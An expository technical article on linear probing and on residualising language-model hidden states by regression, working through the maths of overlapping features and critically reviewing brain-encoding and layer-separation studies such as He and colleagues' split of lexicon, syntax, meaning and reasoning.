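# Linear probes and overlapping features: separating linguistic representations by residualising hidden states

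## What does it mean for features to overlap in a hidden state?

A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression trained on a language model's hidden states to test whether they contain enough information to recover a property of the text, such as a word's part of speech. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts probes among the most widely used tools for studying what neural networks learn. Probe results are hard to interpret because one hidden state mixes many kinds of information, so a probe meant to find grammar may be picking up vocabulary. Residualising is one remedy. It uses regression to predict one state from another and keeps only what the regression fails to predict. How well this works depends on the kind of overlap between the features.

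### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each one. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from the vectors of other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which transforms each token's vector on its own. A hidden state is the vector for one token at one layer. *Where meaning lives* (Tikhomirova and Wulff, 2026) compares several models, including BERT Large, which has 24 layers and 1,024 numbers in each hidden state, and Qwen3-32B, which has 64 layers and 5,120 numbers in each.

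A layer does not compute a replacement for the state. It computes an increment and adds it, a step that Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *The Transformer Cookbook*, build into their definition of a transformer layer. Barez and colleagues unroll these additions into a single sum, which in slightly simplified notation is

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$, $h_0$ is the embedding, and $a_k$ and $m_k$ are the vectors that the attention and feed-forward parts of layer $k$ add. The formula leaves out normalisation, a rescaling step. The state after layer 20 is therefore the embedding plus forty of these vectors. Interpretability researchers call this running sum the "residual stream", which is unrelated to the residual of a regression.

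A layer can cancel information in the hidden state by adding the negative of what is already there, and the *Cookbook* includes a recipe for a feed-forward layer that cancels its own input exactly. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore goes too far in claiming that the additive structure ensures that information survives from layer to layer. How much early content survives in a trained model has to be determined empirically.

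*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) used probes on 25 models to test how well a word's lexeme (the dictionary form, *walk* for *walked*) and its inflection, such as tense or number, can be recovered. In English, linear probes recovered the lexeme with an accuracy of 0.8 to 1.0 in the early layers and less accurately in later layers, while accuracy for inflection stayed at about 0.9 to 1.0 throughout. In Turkish, lexeme accuracy fell from 0.95 to 0.25.

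Li and Subramani also probed the attention outputs separately from the full hidden state. In the middle layers, lexeme accuracy was roughly 0.2 to 0.4 on the attention outputs and 0.6 to 0.9 on the full state, as one would expect if much of the word information at that depth comes from earlier layers and remains in the sum. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) is consistent with this. It reports that middle layers add vectors nearly perpendicular to the existing state, and adding a perpendicular vector cannot shrink that state. Some experimental designs give early content its own channel. *Multi-Stream Residual Computation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a model with two parallel streams, one of which holds an early state almost unchanged while the other evolves.

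### Training and scoring a linear probe

To train a probe, a researcher runs labelled text through the model, saves the hidden state of each token at one layer, and fits a linear function from states to labels. The labelled property is the probe target. When the target is a category, the usual score is accuracy on tokens held out of training. When it is a number, such as how concrete people judge a word to be, the score is usually $R^2$, the share of the variation in the held-out labels that the probe explains.

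Many studies fit the function by ridge regression, which is least-squares regression with a penalty on large coefficients. It looks for the coefficients that make the squared prediction errors, plus α times the sum of the squared coefficients, as small as possible. The solution has a closed form:

$$W = (X^\top X + \alpha I)^{-1} X^\top Y$$

Each row of $X$ is the hidden state of one token, the same row of $Y$ is its label, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $W$ contains the coefficients. A larger α pulls the coefficients closer to zero. This shrinkage is hard to do without because hidden states have so many coordinates. Plain least squares has no unique solution when there are more coordinates than words, and Tikhomirova and Wulff fitted probes on samples of 4,000 words to hidden states with up to 5,376 coordinates. They set α between 1,000 and 10,000.

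A high probe score shows that some linear function of the hidden state predicts the label, at least in text like the test text. It does not show that later layers use the labelled property, or that the model represents it separately from everything else. Barez and colleagues warn that the probe may be detecting something that is only correlated with the target. To judge whether the property is represented separately, one has to know what else in the state could have produced the same score.

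### Reading the word instead of the category

Suppose a hidden state encodes only which word it belongs to. The vocabulary has four words, *the*, *dog*, *cat* and *barked*, and the state has four coordinates, with a 1 in the current word's coordinate and 0 elsewhere. A linear probe for "noun" can classify every word correctly by putting a weight of 1 on the *dog* and *cat* coordinates and 0 on the other two. The probe's weights group *dog* with *cat* because the training labels do, although nothing in the hidden state groups them.

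*Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a standard mistake with a hypothetical probe that predicts grammatical category with 85% accuracy. The researcher concludes that the model encodes grammatical category. But many words occur almost exclusively in one category, so the probe may be detecting the identity of the word, which is usually enough to predict its category.

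Real models come close to this. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) trained part-of-speech probes on Llama-3-8B, using an English corpus with grammatical labels. Accuracy was 88% on the raw embeddings, which contain no context because a token's embedding is the same wherever it occurs. By layer 30, with context added, accuracy had risen to 92%. Word identity cannot always determine part of speech, partly because some words are ambiguous. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) gives the example of *love*, which is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb.

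The best-known check on such shortcuts is the control task from Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, then trained the same kind of probe to predict those tags. Random tags have no linguistic content, so the probe can succeed only by memorising each word's tag. On ELMo, a language model that predates the spread of transformers, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags. Hewitt and Liang call this difference, here 26 points, selectivity.

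Bondielli and colleagues ran a similar check on a probe that used a sparse re-encoding of the layer-30 state. It scored 88% on real tags and 54% on random ones, and they concluded that word identity plays only a minor role. That conclusion is hard to accept because their embedding baseline, a probe given only token identity, also reached 88%. The gap between real and random tags likely arises because similar words have similar embeddings and tend to share a real tag, whereas a random tag has to be learned word by word. A poor score on random tags is therefore evidence against rote memorising, but it doesn't show whether the probe depends on word identity.

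Shen and colleagues also ran the regression in the opposite direction, predicting BERT's hidden states from a set of lexical and syntactic features. The lexical features mattered more, but removing only the syntactic ones still made the prediction worse. BERT's states therefore hold some grammatical information that the lexical features do not account for, which an accuracy score could not have shown.

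### Correlated labels, tilted directions, carried content

Overlap between two features can mean that their labels are correlated in the data, that their directions in the hidden-state space are not perpendicular, or that a later state carries one of them forward from an earlier layer. Any of these can occur without the other two, and two-dimensional states are enough to show this.

Let each token have two properties, $a$ and $b$, each equal to +1 or −1: say, noun or verb, and common or rare. The model stores $a$ by adding $a$ times a direction $u$ to the state, and $b$ by adding $b$ times a direction $v$. Whether the labels overlap is a question about covariance, which is positive when tokens above average on one property tend to be above average on the other:

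$$\mathrm{cov}(a,b) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i-\bar a)(b_i-\bar b)$$

The sum runs over the $n$ tokens of the dataset, and the bars mark averages. Correlation is covariance divided by the two standard deviations, $s_a$ and $s_b$, which puts it on a scale from −1 to 1:

$$r = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(a,b)}{s_a s_b}$$

For the directions the corresponding measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

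$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The formula uses only the two vectors, not any tokens.

Two properties can have correlated labels even when a model stores them along perpendicular directions. In a simple example, a single layer adds properties $a$ and $b$ to an empty state along $u=(1,0)$ and $v=(0,1)$ respectively. Of 100 tokens, 45 have both properties at +1, 45 have both at −1, and the other ten split evenly between the two mixed combinations. The correlation of the labels is 0.8 and the cosine similarity of the directions is 0. A probe for $a$ that uses only the second coordinate, where the model stores $b$, is still right for 90 of the 100 tokens. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) recounts that correlated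 features also tended to occupy perpendicular dimensions in toy models that Elhage and colleagues trained in 2022.

The labels can instead be uncorrelated, with 25 tokens in each of the four combinations, while the second direction is tilted to $v=(0.6,0.8)$, which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with $u$. The dot product of the state with $u$ is then $a+0.6b$, so changing $b$ from −1 to +1 raises the reading of $a$ by 1.2 even though $a$ is unchanged. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls such directions entangled and cites a case in which pushing a model's states towards positive sentiment also made it refuse fewer harmful requests.

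A trained probe can compensate for the tilt. Reading along $(1,-0.75)$ returns exactly $a$, because the two contributions of $b$ cancel. The probe's direction then differs from the one along which the model stores the property. In this example the two are still fairly close, with a cosine similarity of 0.8, but *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that they can be almost perpendicular. Some tilt may be unavoidable in practice. A space of $d$ dimensions can hold only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, and under the superposition hypothesis, which Barez and colleagues treat as plausible but unproven, models encode far more features than that.

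Carried content can occur even when the labels are uncorrelated and the feature directions are perpendicular, so that correlation and cosine similarity are both zero. In a two-layer example, the first layer produces the state $(a,0)$, and the second adds $(0,b)$ to give $(a,b)$. A probe on the second layer recovers $a$ perfectly, although that layer did nothing with $a$. Someone who ran only that probe might credit the second layer with computing it. Regressing the second state on the first would predict the first coordinate and leave $(0,b)$. Residualising is best suited to this case.

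In trained models, different kinds of overlap occur together. For example, a probe may find part of speech at layer 30 of Llama-3-8B. Word identity and part of speech are correlated in the corpus, and the residual stream may also have carried the word's identity up from the embedding.

### Two meanings of "orthogonal"

Papers on probing use "orthogonal" both for labels or features with zero covariance and for directions with zero cosine similarity. If we subtract the averages from $a$ and $b$ and treat each one's values over all $n$ tokens as a vector, zero covariance means that the two vectors are perpendicular. *Orthogonality in Statistics* notes that this is why the word often means uncorrelated in statistics. These vectors have one dimension for every token in the dataset, whereas $u$ and $v$ have one for every coordinate of the hidden state. In the example with correlated labels, $u$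 and $v$ were perpendicular but the vectors of label values were not.

Papers on language models sometimes conflate perpendicular directions with statistically independent concepts. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) takes a cosine similarity near zero to suggest "orthogonality and independence". *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) separates the two ideas. If two directions are perpendicular, a component along one does not affect a dot-product reading of the other, but the concepts may still be statistically dependent in the data. It is clearer to call two quantities *uncorrelated across tokens* when their covariance over the dataset is zero, and two vectors *perpendicular* when their cosine similarity is zero. Calling representations *disentangled* is a stronger claim, because it means that each carries one kind of information and not the others, and it needs separate evidence.

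## How does regressing one hidden state on another isolate what is new?

In the two-layer example above, the new part of the second state was $b$, but it is harder to identify in a trained model because later layers may rescale, mix or partly cancel the earlier content. A regression can estimate from data how the two states correspond.

### The procedure

First choose the state to clean, say the hidden state at layer 20, and the state to remove from it, say layer 6. Run a large sample of text through the model and save both vectors for every token. Put the layer-6 states in the rows of a matrix $X$ and the layer-20 states in the same rows of a matrix $Y$, and subtract from each column its average over the sample. Then find the matrix $W$ that makes the squared prediction errors, summed over all tokens and coordinates, as small as possible:

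$$\min_W \lVert Y - XW \rVert^2$$

This is the regression that trains a linear probe, with hidden states in place of labels. Each column of $W$ predicts one coordinate of the layer-20 state from all the coordinates of the layer-6 state. Subtracting the prediction gives the residual:

$$E = Y - XW$$

The residual for each token is a vector with as many coordinates as the layer-20 state, so it can replace that state in any later analysis. Residualising new text means subtracting the stored averages from its hidden states, multiplying the layer-6 states by the same $W$, and subtracting the result from the layer-20 states.

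The residual counts as new because of a condition that the best $W$ has to satisfy. Take a single earlier coordinate with values $x_i$ and a single later coordinate with residuals $e_i$. Raising the slope by a small amount $\delta$ changes the sum of squared errors to

$$\sum_i (e_i - \delta x_i)^2 = \sum_i e_i^2 - 2\delta \sum_i x_i e_i + \delta^2 \sum_i x_i^2$$

If $\sum x_i e_i$ were positive, a small positive $\delta$ would lower the total. If it were negative, a small negative $\delta$ would do so. The slope can be the best one only if the sum is zero. The same argument for every pair of coordinates gives the normal equations, and solving them gives the least-squares formula:

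$$X^\top (Y - XW) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad W = (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top Y$$

The formula is the ridge solution with $\alpha = 0$, and it requires $X^\top X$ to be invertible. Each entry of $X^\top E$ is the sum over tokens of one earlier coordinate times one residual coordinate, which equals $n$ times their covariance because the columns have mean zero. The normal equations set $X^\top E$ to zero, so every coordinate of the residual is uncorrelated across tokens with every coordinate of the earlier state. The same holds for weighted sums of coordinates, so on the text used for fitting, a linear regression from the residual back to the earlier state explains none of the earlier state's variance.

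### Four tokens worked through

Suppose that each state has only one coordinate and the sample has four tokens. The earlier state is (−1, −1, 1, 1) and the later one is (−3, −1, 1, 3). Both already have an average of zero. The slope is

$$w = \frac{\sum x_i y_i}{\sum x_i^2} = \frac{3+1+1+3}{1+1+1+1} = 2$$

| Token | Earlier state | Later state | Prediction | Residual | Earlier × residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
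| 1 | −1 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column sums to zero, as the normal equations require. The squares of the later values sum to 20 and the squares of the residuals sum to 4, so the earlier state accounts for 80% of the variation in the later one. The remaining 20% distinguishes token 1 from token 2 and token 3 from token 4, which the earlier state cannot do.

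Subtracting the earlier state from the later one, without a regression, gives (−2, 0, 0, 2). This is exactly what the intervening layers added, because each transformer layer adds its output to the existing state. But the difference still overlaps with the earlier state, since the products of their corresponding entries sum to 4 rather than 0. In this example the layers added a second copy of the earlier state along with the new part (−1, 1, −1, 1), and subtraction removes only one of the two copies.

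Regression can also remove too much, because it takes out whatever is predictable from the first state, whether or not the model copied it from there. In the example of correlated labels, where $a$ and $b$ had a correlation of 0.8, suppose that a first layer stores $a$ and a second layer computes $b$ without using $a$. Regressing the second state on the first predicts $0.8a$ for the coordinate that holds $b$ and leaves $b-0.8a$. This residual has only 36% of the variance of $b$, even though the second layer computed all of $b$.

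### Removing annotated properties

Researchers can also regress hidden states on linguistic labels to remove what the labels predict. Oota, Gupta and Toneva (2022) did this in *Joint processing of linguistic properties in brains and language models* to find out which linguistic information makes BERT's hidden states good predictors of brain activity. They used functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through blood oxygen, to study 18 people listening to a story. With the help of a parser, they labelled the story for six properties: sentence length, the depth of the syntactic tree, the sequence of phrases at the top of the tree, the tense of the main verb, whether the subject was singular or plural, and whether the object was singular or plural. For every property except sentence length, all the words in a sentence received the same label.

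The regression predicted hidden states from labels. $X$ had a single column, with the label of each of the story's 8,267 words, and $Y$ held the 768 coordinates of BERT's hidden state at one layer. For a two-valued label such as tense, if we ignore the penalty, a regression with an intercept predicts each group's average state, so subtracting the prediction gives the present-tense and past-tense words the same average. Sentence length and tree depth had three values each. A single numerical column can then remove only a straight-line trend from low to high, so the middle group's average may still differ from the others.

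Oota and colleagues checked the removal with linear probes. Accuracy on subject number fell from 92–97%, depending on the layer, to 49–56%, and accuracy on tense fell from 87–89% to 43–59%. They then trained encoding models, which are regressions that predict brain recordings from a model's hidden states, on both the original and the cleaned states. Removing any one of the six properties significantly lowered the correlation between predicted and actual recordings, but removing a label with random values did not. With all six properties removed, the states still predicted a substantial part of the brain activity.

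The random label is a weak control. A label drawn at random for each word has almost no correlation with the hidden states, so the fitted coefficients are close to zero and the subtraction changes almost nothing. The control shows that the procedure itself does no harm, but not that the drop is specific to tense or syntax, because any label that correlates with the states would take something out of them. A harder test would use one random label for all the words in a sentence, since most of the real labels are also the same throughout a sentence.

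The cleaned states also lost information that the experimenters had not targeted. Subject number and object number are highly correlated in this story. Removing subject number cut the average accuracy on object number from 94% to 71%, while removing any of the other four properties cut it to 86%. Accuracy on tense stayed at about 87% whichever other property was removed. Oota and colleagues acknowledge that removing a property also removes anything correlated with it, and suggest larger datasets as a remedy. More data would help if the correlation is an accident of one story, but not if plural subjects tend to occur with plural objects in English generally.

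Oota and colleagues also asked which property explains why the middle layers of BERT predict the brain best. For each property, they correlated the loss in probe accuracy with the loss in brain prediction across layers. The whole-brain correlation was about 0.45 for the two syntactic properties and between 0.22 and 0.26 for the other four. They concluded that syntax matters most for the pattern, though BERT's 12 layers provide few data points for distinguishing these correlations.

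### Removing single words from their context

Oota and colleagues built on *Combining computational controls with natural text reveals new aspects of meaning composition* (Toneva, Mitchell and Wehbe, 2022), which removed word embeddings instead of labels. Toneva and colleagues wanted to find out where the brain maintains the meaning that a sentence has beyond its individual words, which they call supra-word meaning. For example, someone who reads "Mary finished the apple" understands that Mary ate it, although no word in the sentence means "eat". A language model's hidden states probably contain some supra-word meaning, but they also contain the individual words, so a brain region that responds only to single words could look as if it represented supra-word meaning.

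Toneva and colleagues took a hidden state of ELMo computed from the text up to the previous word and regressed it on the context-free embeddings of 25 consecutive words, joined into one long vector. The last of the 25 was the current word, which ELMo had not yet processed. It belongs among the regressors because ELMo is trained to predict words from their context, so its state is strongly related to the word that comes next. The supplement to the published version, *Combining computational controls with natural text reveals aspects of meaning composition* (2022), reports that the original state depended heavily on the words closest to it, while the residual did not depend strongly on any single word.

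The residual was bound to contain something, because ELMo combines words nonlinearly and the regression removes only a linear function of them. Toneva and colleagues tested whether it predicts brain activity, using MRI recordings of nine people reading a chapter of a Harry Potter book, one word every half second. The original state predicted activity in all eight of the language and meaning regions examined, but the residual did so only in the anterior and posterior temporal lobes. The residual also predicted activity in these two regions when six other people watched a film, and when GPT-2 replaced ELMo. Each replication added two further regions, but not the same two, so the temporal lobes are the dependable part of the finding. Many neuroscientists had regarded the posterior temporal lobe as mainly a site for the meanings of single words.

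The results were very different with magnetoencephalography, which records the magnetic fields of neural activity. For each of eight readers, the recordings gave 6,120 combinations of sensor and time window. According to the supplement, the original state significantly predicted between 1,636 and 5,100 of these per reader, and the residual between 0 and 21. So almost everything in ELMo's state that helped predict these recordings was linearly predictable from the individual words. Researchers could not have learned this from an encoding model trained on the original state alone.

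It is harder to say what the residual contains. In the referee reports, which Nature Computational Science released as *Peer Review Information* (2022), one referee listed several kinds of composed meaning, such as the unripeness of a "green banana", and objected that nobody knew which of them the residual encoded. Another wanted a test on phrases with human annotations before any brain analysis. Toneva and colleagues reply in the paper that listing the residual's contents would not establish what predicts brain activity, because it could be something unmeasured that the residual also contains.

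The reply is correct, but it is also a reason for caution about the name "supra-word meaning". The regression determines only what the residual lacks. As Toneva and colleagues concede, a nonlinear function of a single word's embedding could remain in the residual. It would then count as supra-word meaning even though it involves no composition.

### Removing a neighbouring word or an earlier layer

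A recent application shows how narrow the guarantee of the normal equations is. Researchers had found that a word's embedding predicts brain activity recorded before the listener hears the word, and had taken this as evidence that the brain anticipates it. In *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026) suspected a simpler cause. Neighbouring words are correlated, so the next word's embedding also carries information about the current word. As a possible correction, they regressed each word's embedding on the previous word's, using ordinary least squares. In "You know my methods", this removes *You* from *know*, *know* from *my*, and *my* from *methods*.

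The residuals no longer predicted the embeddings of earlier words, but they still predicted the sound of the preceding word. The regression makes the residuals uncorrelated with the preceding word's embedding and with any linear function of it, but a word's sound is not a linear function of its embedding. The residual vector for *Holmes* can still identify the word, so a new regression can learn that the sound of *Sherlock* tends to come before it. Schönmann and colleagues conclude that correcting one representation cannot remove a dependency that exists in the language itself.

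The last option is to regress out an earlier layer of the same model. *Context free and context-dependent conceptual representation in the brain* describes regressing ELMo's lowest layer, which has one fixed vector per word, out of the top layer to control for context-independent meaning. In *Far from the Shallow*, He, Zhong and colleagues (2025) applied such regressions to a series of layers to separate words, syntax, meaning and reasoning.

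Regressing a hidden state on a label removes only one clearly defined property, along with whatever correlates with it. Regressing on an earlier layer needs no annotation and removes far more, including properties that nobody has thought to label, but one then has to find out separately what that layer contained.

### Fitting the map

The regression has to be fitted on many more tokens than the earlier hidden state has coordinates. The podcast transcript that He and colleagues wanted to analyse has 5,136 words, by Schönmann and colleagues' count, and the hidden states have 5,120 coordinates. With an intercept, least squares would have 5,121 parameters for each coordinate of the later state, enough to match that state almost perfectly whatever it contained. Even if the later states were random numbers unrelated to the earlier ones, the regression would leave on average only about 0.3% of their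 variation. He and colleagues instead fitted the map on about 160,000 tokens from 16 episodes of the podcast, which would leave about 97% of the same random variation.

Toneva and colleagues had more regressors than words. Their 25 GPT-2 embeddings, with 768 coordinates each, gave 19,200 regressors, while the book chapter had 5,176 words. Plain least squares could fit the training text perfectly and leave a residual of zero. One referee asked why they had used ridge regression, and avoiding this problem is a sufficient reason. They chose the penalty strength, α, by nested cross-validation, which means setting aside part of the training text, trying several values, and keeping the one that best predicts the part set aside. This protects the residual from overfitting, but a penalised regression no longer satisfies the normal equations exactly, so it leaves some of the earlier state in the residual.

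Oota and colleagues' regressions use a single column of labels, so there is little danger of overfitting in this sense. But the number of words overstates the evidence when all the words in a sentence share a label, because the sample then has only as many independent labels as sentences.

Without an intercept, the regression can leave a residual that is still correlated with the earlier state. Add 1 to each earlier state in the four-token example, which gives (0, 0, 2, 2), and fit a slope without an intercept. The slope is now 1 and the residual is (−3, −1, −1, 1). Its products with the earlier state still sum to zero, but the averages are no longer zero, and the covariance of the two is 1. An intercept of −2 restores the slope of 2 and the original residual. Subtracting the averages before fitting has the same effect. The formulas in Oota and colleagues and in He and colleagues have no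 intercept, but regression software often adds one automatically, so anyone repeating such an analysis would need to check the code.

The last decision is which text to use for fitting. On the fitting text, an unpenalised residual is exactly uncorrelated with the earlier state, but the map may overfit and remove new information along with old. On other text, the map has not been fitted to the tokens it is applied to, but the correlation is only approximately zero, and it can be large if the slope differs between the texts. Suppose that two new tokens have earlier states (−1, 1) and later states (−1, 1). The map from the four-token example predicts (−2, 2) and leaves a residual of (1, −1), which has a perfect negative correlation with the earlier state because the map's slope is 2 and the slope in the new text is 1.

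Cross-validation is a common compromise. Toneva and colleagues fitted their map in four rounds, each time holding out one part of the data. For the encoding models, they held out whole scanning runs and discarded the recordings next to each boundary. Neighbouring words share most of their context, so a random split would put near-duplicates in both the training and test data. He and colleagues included the target episode among the 16 used for fitting, but it makes up only about 3% of the tokens, so it can have had little influence on the map. Whichever text is used to fit the map, the covariance between the residual and the removed state is easy to compute on the text under analysis, and a value far from zero means that the map does not generalise to that text.

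## How was the method used to separate words, syntax, meaning and reasoning?

He and colleagues wanted to know whether reasoning leaves its own trace in brain activity. Most earlier encoding models had used whole hidden states, and He and colleagues suspected that information about words and syntax in those states was masking the rest. They used linear probes to find the layers by which a language model has encoded syntax, meaning and reasoning. They then regressed each of these layers on the one before it in the series and treated the residuals as separate representations of the three. The probes were needed to interpret the residuals, because no annotation establishes what either layer in a regression contains.

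The researchers used the base version of Qwen2.5-14B, which has not been trained to follow instructions. The model has 48 layers, and each hidden state has 5,120 coordinates. Of the Qwen models they tested, it had the best average score on three reasoning tasks.

### Choosing the layers

The probes had to classify sentences from minimal pairs, which are two nearly identical sentences, only one of them correct. The syntax pairs came from BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, whose 67 tests cover different grammatical rules. For example, "The cats annoy Tim" is correct, but "The cats annoys Tim" is not.

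For meaning and reasoning, He and colleagues used two sets of sentences that Misra, Rayz and Ettinger introduced in *COMPS* (2022). The meaning set, COMPS-BASE, contains pairs such as "An oven can heat food" and "A refrigerator can heat food". Both sentences are grammatical, so telling which is true requires some knowledge of what the appliances do. The reasoning set, COMPS-WUGS-DIST, replaces the familiar noun with a nonsense word defined in the text. Both members of a pair might begin "A wug is a robin. A dax is a penguin." The true one continues "Therefore, a wug can fly", and the false one has *dax* in place of *wug*. The penguin is a distractor, so an association between *robin* and *fly* is not enough to identify the true one. He and colleagues also illustrate this set with ovens and refrigerators, but the sentences that Misra and colleagues wrote for it are all about animals.

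For each layer, He and colleagues took the hidden state of the last token in every sentence and trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs a probability, to separate correct sentences from incorrect ones. To exclude syntax tests that can be solved from vocabulary alone, they also trained a bag-of-words model, which uses the words in a sentence but ignores their order, and dropped every BLiMP test on which it scored above 0.6. They report 29 remaining tests when describing the data but 26 when describing computing time. They kept both COMPS sets without applying this filter.

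The saturation layer is the earliest layer that no later layer beats by a set margin. If $A(\ell)$ is the probe's accuracy at layer $\ell$ and $\varepsilon$ is the margin, it is

$$L = \min\{\ell : A(\ell') - A(\ell) < \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } \ell' > \ell\}$$

The layer selected can depend on the margin, ε, which He et al. define only as a small tolerance. For example, if accuracy over five layers is 0.60, 0.80, 0.88, 0.90 and 0.91, a margin of 0.05 selects the third layer, 0.02 selects the fourth, and 0.15 selects the second.

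In Qwen2.5-14B, syntax saturated at layer 6, meaning at layer 20 and reasoning at layer 30. Other results match this only partly. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) averages the vectors of sentences that share structure or content, and finds meaning clearest in the central layers but syntax prominent over a wider range. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained probes to tell ordinary sentences from ones with inserted, deleted or shuffled words. The middle layers generally did best in the six models they studied. Neither result contradicts a saturation layer of 6, since the models differ and a probe can go on improving by less than ε, but both are a reason to doubt that a model has stopped processing syntax by that layer.

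He and colleagues repeated the search in other Qwen models. They mention 17 in the text but list only 14 in their table. The averages they report elsewhere are correct only if there were 17, so the table probably omits three. The last column below gives each model's accuracy on the reasoning set, where chance is 0.5.

| Model | Syntax layer | Meaning layer | Reasoning layer | Reasoning accuracy |
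|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.8B | 11 | 11 | 14 | 0.522 |
| Qwen-7B | 11 | 13 | 15 | 0.641 |
| Qwen-14B | 9 | 16 | 20 | 0.695 |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 10 | 11 | 14 | 0.513 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 9 | 13 | 16 | 0.667 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 8 | 16 | 20 | 0.670 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 10 | 14 | 17 | 0.586 |
| Qwen2-7B | 7 | 14 | 18 | 0.636 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7 | 14 | 18 | 0.605 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | 15 | 19 | 0.673 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 6 | 20 | 30 | 0.691 |
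| Qwen3-1.7B | 9 | 16 | 19 | 0.500 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7 | 20 | 23 | 0.629 |
| Qwen3-14B | 5 | 17 | 27 | 0.716 |

The order is the same in every row, except that syntax and meaning tie in Qwen-1.8B. The spacing is much less regular. Reasoning saturates two to four layers after meaning in 12 of the 14 models, but ten layers after it in Qwen2.5-14B. Some rows should count for less than others. Qwen3-1.7B, for example, scored exactly at chance on the reasoning set, yet the table lists a reasoning layer for it. If the accuracies come from the probes, as they appear to, that layer marks a plateau in the accuracy of a probe that never detected reasoning.

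Two other benchmarks gave similar layers for reasoning. ProntoQA requires five steps of deduction from invented rules, such as that snakes are cows. WinoGrande tests the use of common sense to work out what a sentence refers to. For example, if John moved a couch from the garage to the backyard to create space, the small place is the garage. Both benchmarks saturated at layer 29 in Qwen2.5-14B, and across the models they differed from the COMPS layer by less than one layer on average, so the result does not depend on invented words such as "wug" and "dax". However, all three benchmarks require the model to combine information from different parts of a text, which may take about 30 layers whether or not the text calls for an inference.

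### A chain of three regressions

With the layers chosen, He and colleagues defined four vectors for each token. $H_\ell$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$, and $g_1$, $g_2$ and $g_3$ are ridge regressions fitted on the 160,000 podcast tokens:

$$
\begin{aligned}
E_{\text{lexicon}} &= H_0 \\
E_{\text{syntax}} &= H_6 - g_1(H_0) \\
E_{\text{meaning}} &= H_{20} - g_2(H_6) \\
E_{\text{reasoning}} &= H_{30} - g_3(H_{20})
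\end{aligned}
$$

Minimal pairs were used to choose the layers but not to fit the regressions, so the regressions also removed content unrelated to syntax or meaning.

The lexicon vector is the state at layer 0, which He and colleagues treat as free of context, and it describes only the current word. Toneva and colleagues regressed out 25 consecutive words, but regressing layer 6 on layer 0 can remove only what the current token's embedding predicts. If attention has added the previous word's identity by layer 6, that information stays in the "syntax" residual, even though it is lexical.

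### Do the residuals match their names?

He and colleagues argue algebraically that the residuals are approximately uncorrelated across tokens, assuming that deeper layers retain what earlier ones encoded. They also compared the vectors' directions by computing the cosine similarity between each pair of a token's four vectors, taking absolute values so that positive and negative ones could not cancel, and averaging over tokens. The highest average for the raw states was 0.751, between layers 20 and 30. No pair of residuals averaged above 0.045, although a value this small is less surprising in 5,120 dimensions than in two or three.

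He and colleagues then retrained the probes on the residuals to test what each one contains, which neither result shows. Each residual did best on the task it was named after, with an accuracy similar to that of the raw state. Accuracy on the syntax task fell by 33.8% for the meaning residual and by 36.8% for the reasoning residual. Accuracy on the meaning task fell by 19.4% for the reasoning residual. These substantial losses are the best evidence in the study that the regressions removed what they were supposed to remove.

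Residualising did not fully separate meaning from syntax and reasoning. On the meaning task, the reasoning residual still scored 0.605 and the syntax residual 0.589, where chance is 0.5. Sampling error is too small to explain these above-chance scores. The meaning set has about 99,000 sentences, and even if only a tenth of them were used for testing, the standard error would be about half a percentage point.

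The reasoning residual at layer 30 kept between 35% and 42% of the raw state's advantage over chance on the meaning task. The range depends on whether the 19.4% fall is in percentage points, which would put the raw state's score at about 0.80, or is a proportion of the original score, which would put it at about 0.75.

He and colleagues conclude that the remaining scores of 0.589 and 0.605 reflect lexical cues in the dataset, and that residualising had removed spurious lexical and structural information. Their bag-of-words model scored 0.665 on the meaning task, higher than either residual. If that model simply adds up a weight for each word, it can learn that certain nouns occur more often in true sentences than in false ones, but not that ovens in particular heat food.

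The two halves of this conclusion conflict. A probe can exploit lexical cues only if the residual contains lexical information, which the reasoning residual was supposed to have lost along with meaning. The bag-of-words score of 0.665 is a fair estimate of the score achievable from vocabulary alone on this task. Chance is still 0.5, so a score between the two means that the residual contains linearly readable information about the sentence. The comparison does not show whether this information concerns words or meanings.

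The bag-of-words score of 0.665 also raises a doubt about the meaning task itself, because the task would have failed the filter that He and colleagues applied to BLiMP. The weakness comes from training a classifier on the sentences, which Misra and colleagues did not intend. They compared the probabilities that a model assigns to a phrase such as "can fly" after each of the two subjects. That comparison requires no training on the labels, so no classifier can learn which nouns tend to occur in true sentences.
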